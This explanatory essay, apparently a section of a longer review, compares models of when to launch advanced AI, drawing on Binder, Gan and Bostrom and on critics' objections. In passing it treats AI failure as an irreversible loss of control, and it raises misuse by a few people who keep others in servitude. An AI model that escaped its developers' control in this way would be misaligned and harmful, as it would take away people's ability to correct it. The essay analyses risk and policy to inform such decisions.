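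Binder warns that governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. If a government faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it should launch, according to the formula, once the transition risk falls to 9%. If a new safety technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. The technique could make a catastrophe more likely, but only if the world would otherwise have waited until the risk was below 8%.

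### When failure and collapse are not worth zero

Binder gives failed AI and every other catastrophe a value of 0. The model is easy to extend, although the extension and its results below are not Binder's. Let V be the value of failed AI, as before, and let c be the average value of the future if some other disaster comes first. A c above 0 can represent the chance that survivors rebuild. Launching after t years is then worth

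(1 − e^(−Lt)) × c + e^(−Lt) × (1 − r + rV)

and the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to

r* = L(1 − c) / ((1 − V)(L + k))

The table starts from Alexander's background risk, a k of 0.1 and a transition risk of 20% today, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0, V = 0) | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Collapse keeps half the value (c = 0.5) | 3.2% | 18 years |
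| Collapse keeps four-fifths (c = 0.8) | 1.3% | 27 years |
| Failed AI has a small value (V = 0.1) | 7.2% | 10 years |
| Failed AI is worse than extinction (V = −0.5) | 4.3% | 15 years |
| Failed AI is far worse (V = −4) | 1.3% | 27 years |
| Background risk is 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 30 years |

When k is 0.1, the transition risk halves about every seven years, so any change that halves the launch threshold adds about seven years to the wait. A 50% chance of recovery (c = 0.5) does this because it halves the loss from collapse. Raising V, the value of failed AI relative to success, from 0 to 0.1 matters much less, shortening the wait by only one year. V has an effect comparable to c's only if it is well below zero.

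Reducing the background risk also makes a longer wait worthwhile. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends working on AI safety while also reducing every other existential risk, by promoting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In Binder's model, better vaccines would save lives and also give safety researchers more time.

### How quickly AI becomes safer

The most important assumption is k. The next table keeps c and V at 0 and again starts from a 20% transition risk.

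| k | Time for the transition risk to halve | Wait if L = 0.1% a year | Wait if L = 0.69% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 79 years | None |
| 0.02 | 35 years | 72 years | None |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 46 years | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 30 years | 11 years |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 5 years | 3 years |

With Alexander's background risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the transition risk would halve within about 25 years. If progress is slower, the risk of other disasters grows faster than the risk from AI falls. With a background risk of 0.1%, slow progress justifies waiting for most of a century. Two people who agree on today's transition risk can therefore disagree by 70 years or more about when to launch.

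#### If progress stops

Suppose safety research lowers the risk from 20% to 10% and then achieves nothing more. Further waiting only adds background risk, so the planner should launch AI as soon as the risk reaches 10% or not at all. Binder concludes that if the background risk never falls below some minimum, people should eventually launch AI no matter how dangerous it is, because something else would otherwise destroy them.

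That conclusion depends on c being zero. If c is 0.8 and the transition risk stays at 30%, launching is worth 0.7 and never launching is worth at least 0.8, so giving up AI is better even though civilisation is certain to collapse at some point. The choice follows the break-even formula, with c as the value of the alternative.

Progress might also stop for a while and then resume. Suppose the risk stays at 10% for 20 years and then resumes halving every seven years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the planner should wait through the whole interruption, which raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%. With Alexander's background risk, waiting would lower the chance of success to 79%.

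The transition risk could even rise during a pause if better chips and algorithms led to a sudden leap in capability when the pause ended. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In the model, k would then be negative, and waiting would be harmful even without any background risk.

#### If decline comes later

Alexander expects social decline to take generations, which weakens it as a reason to hurry. The best time to launch depends on the background risk at that time, so what the risk would have been afterwards doesn't matter. If L is 0.1% for the next 75 years and much higher after that, the planner should still wait 30 years and launch at a transition risk of 1%.

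Alexander's more recent figures for a 30-year pause imply a background risk of about 0.5% a year and a wait of 14 years. If social decline does no serious damage during that period, the wait is 18 years.

Later decline matters if AI becomes safer so slowly that people would still be waiting when the decline began. If the transition risk falls at a rate of k = 0.01 a year and the background risk is L = 0.1% a year, the planner should wait 79 years. But if the background risk jumped to 2% a year in year 60, the planner should launch just before the jump, when the transition risk is 11%.

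#### What safety research could achieve

In Binder's model, safety improves with time, but someone has to do the research that improves it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research, and safety research. A pause in which customers got all the computing power would leave safety researchers with none.

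In this model, a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.

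To meet the ceiling, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the risk nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, including the allowed delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

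Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development path. Because the company's computing power quadruples every year, it can start a year late and match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. The plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% even at the lowest productivity for which it works. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

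If the risk halves every 2.9 months, it falls nearly 30 times as fast as in Binder's example, although Gan's figure is for a monthly risk and assumes that safety research gets all the computing power. At that speed, the background risk would hardly affect the decision. Starting from a risk of 20%, Binder's formula gives a wait of 1.5 years with Alexander's background risk and 2.2 years with a background risk of 0.1%. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk.

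### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares them to a patient with advanced heart disease, whose small daily risk of death keeps adding up without surgery. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might help, as long as the patient doesn't wait too long. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

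His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. With a chance x that AI kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy if

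(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the success of anti-ageing medicine. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after AI were also twice as good.

#### The best time for people alive now

When Bostrom allows for a later launch, his model becomes almost the same as Binder's, but it uses each person's yearly risk of death instead of the risk of extinction. An average of 40 remaining years implies a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, which is 25 times Binder's background risk. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people alive now is when it reaches about 19%. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for different levels of transition risk today.

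| Yearly fall in the transition risk | 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 95% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure comes from his formula. His table has 14.3 years instead, apparently copied by mistake from the entry for an 80% risk. The waits are longest when the risk is high and progress is slow, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

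Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in steps. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because the distant centuries of life that AI might bring count for less. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if each extra year of life also adds a little less value than the one before, as it would for someone who refuses a coin toss between death and twice as many remaining years.

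The results are less stable when progress is slow. If the 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the same steps change the recommendation from launching now to waiting 29 years, back to launching now, and then to waiting 4.4 years. A reader who is unsure about discounting should therefore put little weight on any single number from the slow cases.

#### Pausing just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after people have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker systems that may differ from it. Once they have the system itself, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and very slow progress after that.

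The yearly rates in this example are from his scenarios, but the starting risk and exact durations are illustrative.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 4 months | 70% | 13.4% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.0% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 7.8% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

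With a 2.5% yearly risk of death, people alive now should launch after 16 months, when progress slows to 5% a year. A planner who uses Binder's formula with Alexander's background risk should launch at exactly the same time. If the future after a collapse is worth half as much as success, that planner should wait a little over six years. With a background risk of 0.1% and no recovery from collapse, the planner should wait about 31 years. So a short pause can be best on an impersonal view too, but only if something else is quite likely to cause permanent destruction.

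Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly but pause before fully deploying it. In several of his scenarios, they should speed up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. Speeding up without pausing would lose most of the benefit. Bostrom also notes that the leading company might be only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause on its own.

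Safety tests could make a fixed date unnecessary. In another version of the model, the true risk is unknown and may be anywhere from 1% to 99%. The system takes a test each time research has lowered the risk by another 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. A single pass reduces the probability of the 80% risk from one half to about 17%. The same test is much worse at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since systems with either risk usually pass. Bostrom's planner launches sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. The launch typically comes within a year or two, unless the system began with a high risk. The tests only help if companies and governments are willing to act on a failure.

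#### Death as the alternative

Bostrom counts only the life-years of existing people, so the danger of waiting in his model is mostly ordinary death from disease and old age, and civilisational collapse has little effect on the result. Adding all of Alexander's background risk would raise the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to about 3.2%. If safety improves by 10% a year, this would raise the launch threshold only from about 19% to 23%.

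Bostrom's case for haste would therefore be almost as strong if civilisation were certain to last a million years without AI, though an impersonal planner would then have very little reason to hurry. He mentions his own 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Readers who quote his 97% to support the claim that civilisation is doomed without AI are combining two separate arguments.

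### Objections and replies

Nearly all the critics reject the model's narrow moral basis. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who is known for stressing the importance of future generations, to consider only people alive today. He is infuriated that the paper's stated limits make it possible to recommend reckless policies and then, when challenged, claim only to have explored one moral view. He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

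Commenters on LessWrong raised a similar objection, and Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn from working out what each part implies. He added that governments do much more for current citizens than for people who might live millions of years from now, so his earlier papers on the impersonal view were even further from how societies make decisions.

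One commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Another tested how much this matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, willingness to make this small sacrifice would extend the best wait from eight months to about 11 years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend on giving future generations almost no weight.

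Critics also object that the model includes how long and how well people live, but leaves out most of what they want. They may want their children to have good lives, the world to continue, or society to remain understandable. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but points out that concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, since most users already don't understand most of the technology they use. He accepts that accounting for a desire for humanity to continue requires the impersonal analysis he omitted.

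Haggstrom thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it leads to his objection about consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, though he does say that the analysis alone supports no particular policy.

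Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400) and the alternative is 40. The commenter who raised this expected almost everyone to find the deal abhorrent. The example shows that adding up life-years is a poor guide to such choices, although someone could reject the deal as unfair and still accept a gamble in which everyone faced the same risk.

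Other commenters argued that failure could be worse than death. For example, a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculations count a failed launch as the end of life and leave out such futures. If the average failure were half as bad as a successful future is good (V = −0.5), his limit of 97% would fall to 65%.

Several readers asked why the paper gave so little attention to other ways of extending life, such as anti-ageing medicine or preserving people's brains so that later technology could revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks current preservation methods might already work, but notes that hardly anyone uses them and that research on ageing has been slow. The paper does consider falling death rates. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related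 decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years is now.

One commenter wanted a probability for such a breakthrough, and Bostrom didn't offer one. Even a modest probability would noticeably lower the limit of 97%. If people had a one-in-four chance of living another 1,400 years without advanced AI, they would live another 380 years on average instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 73%.
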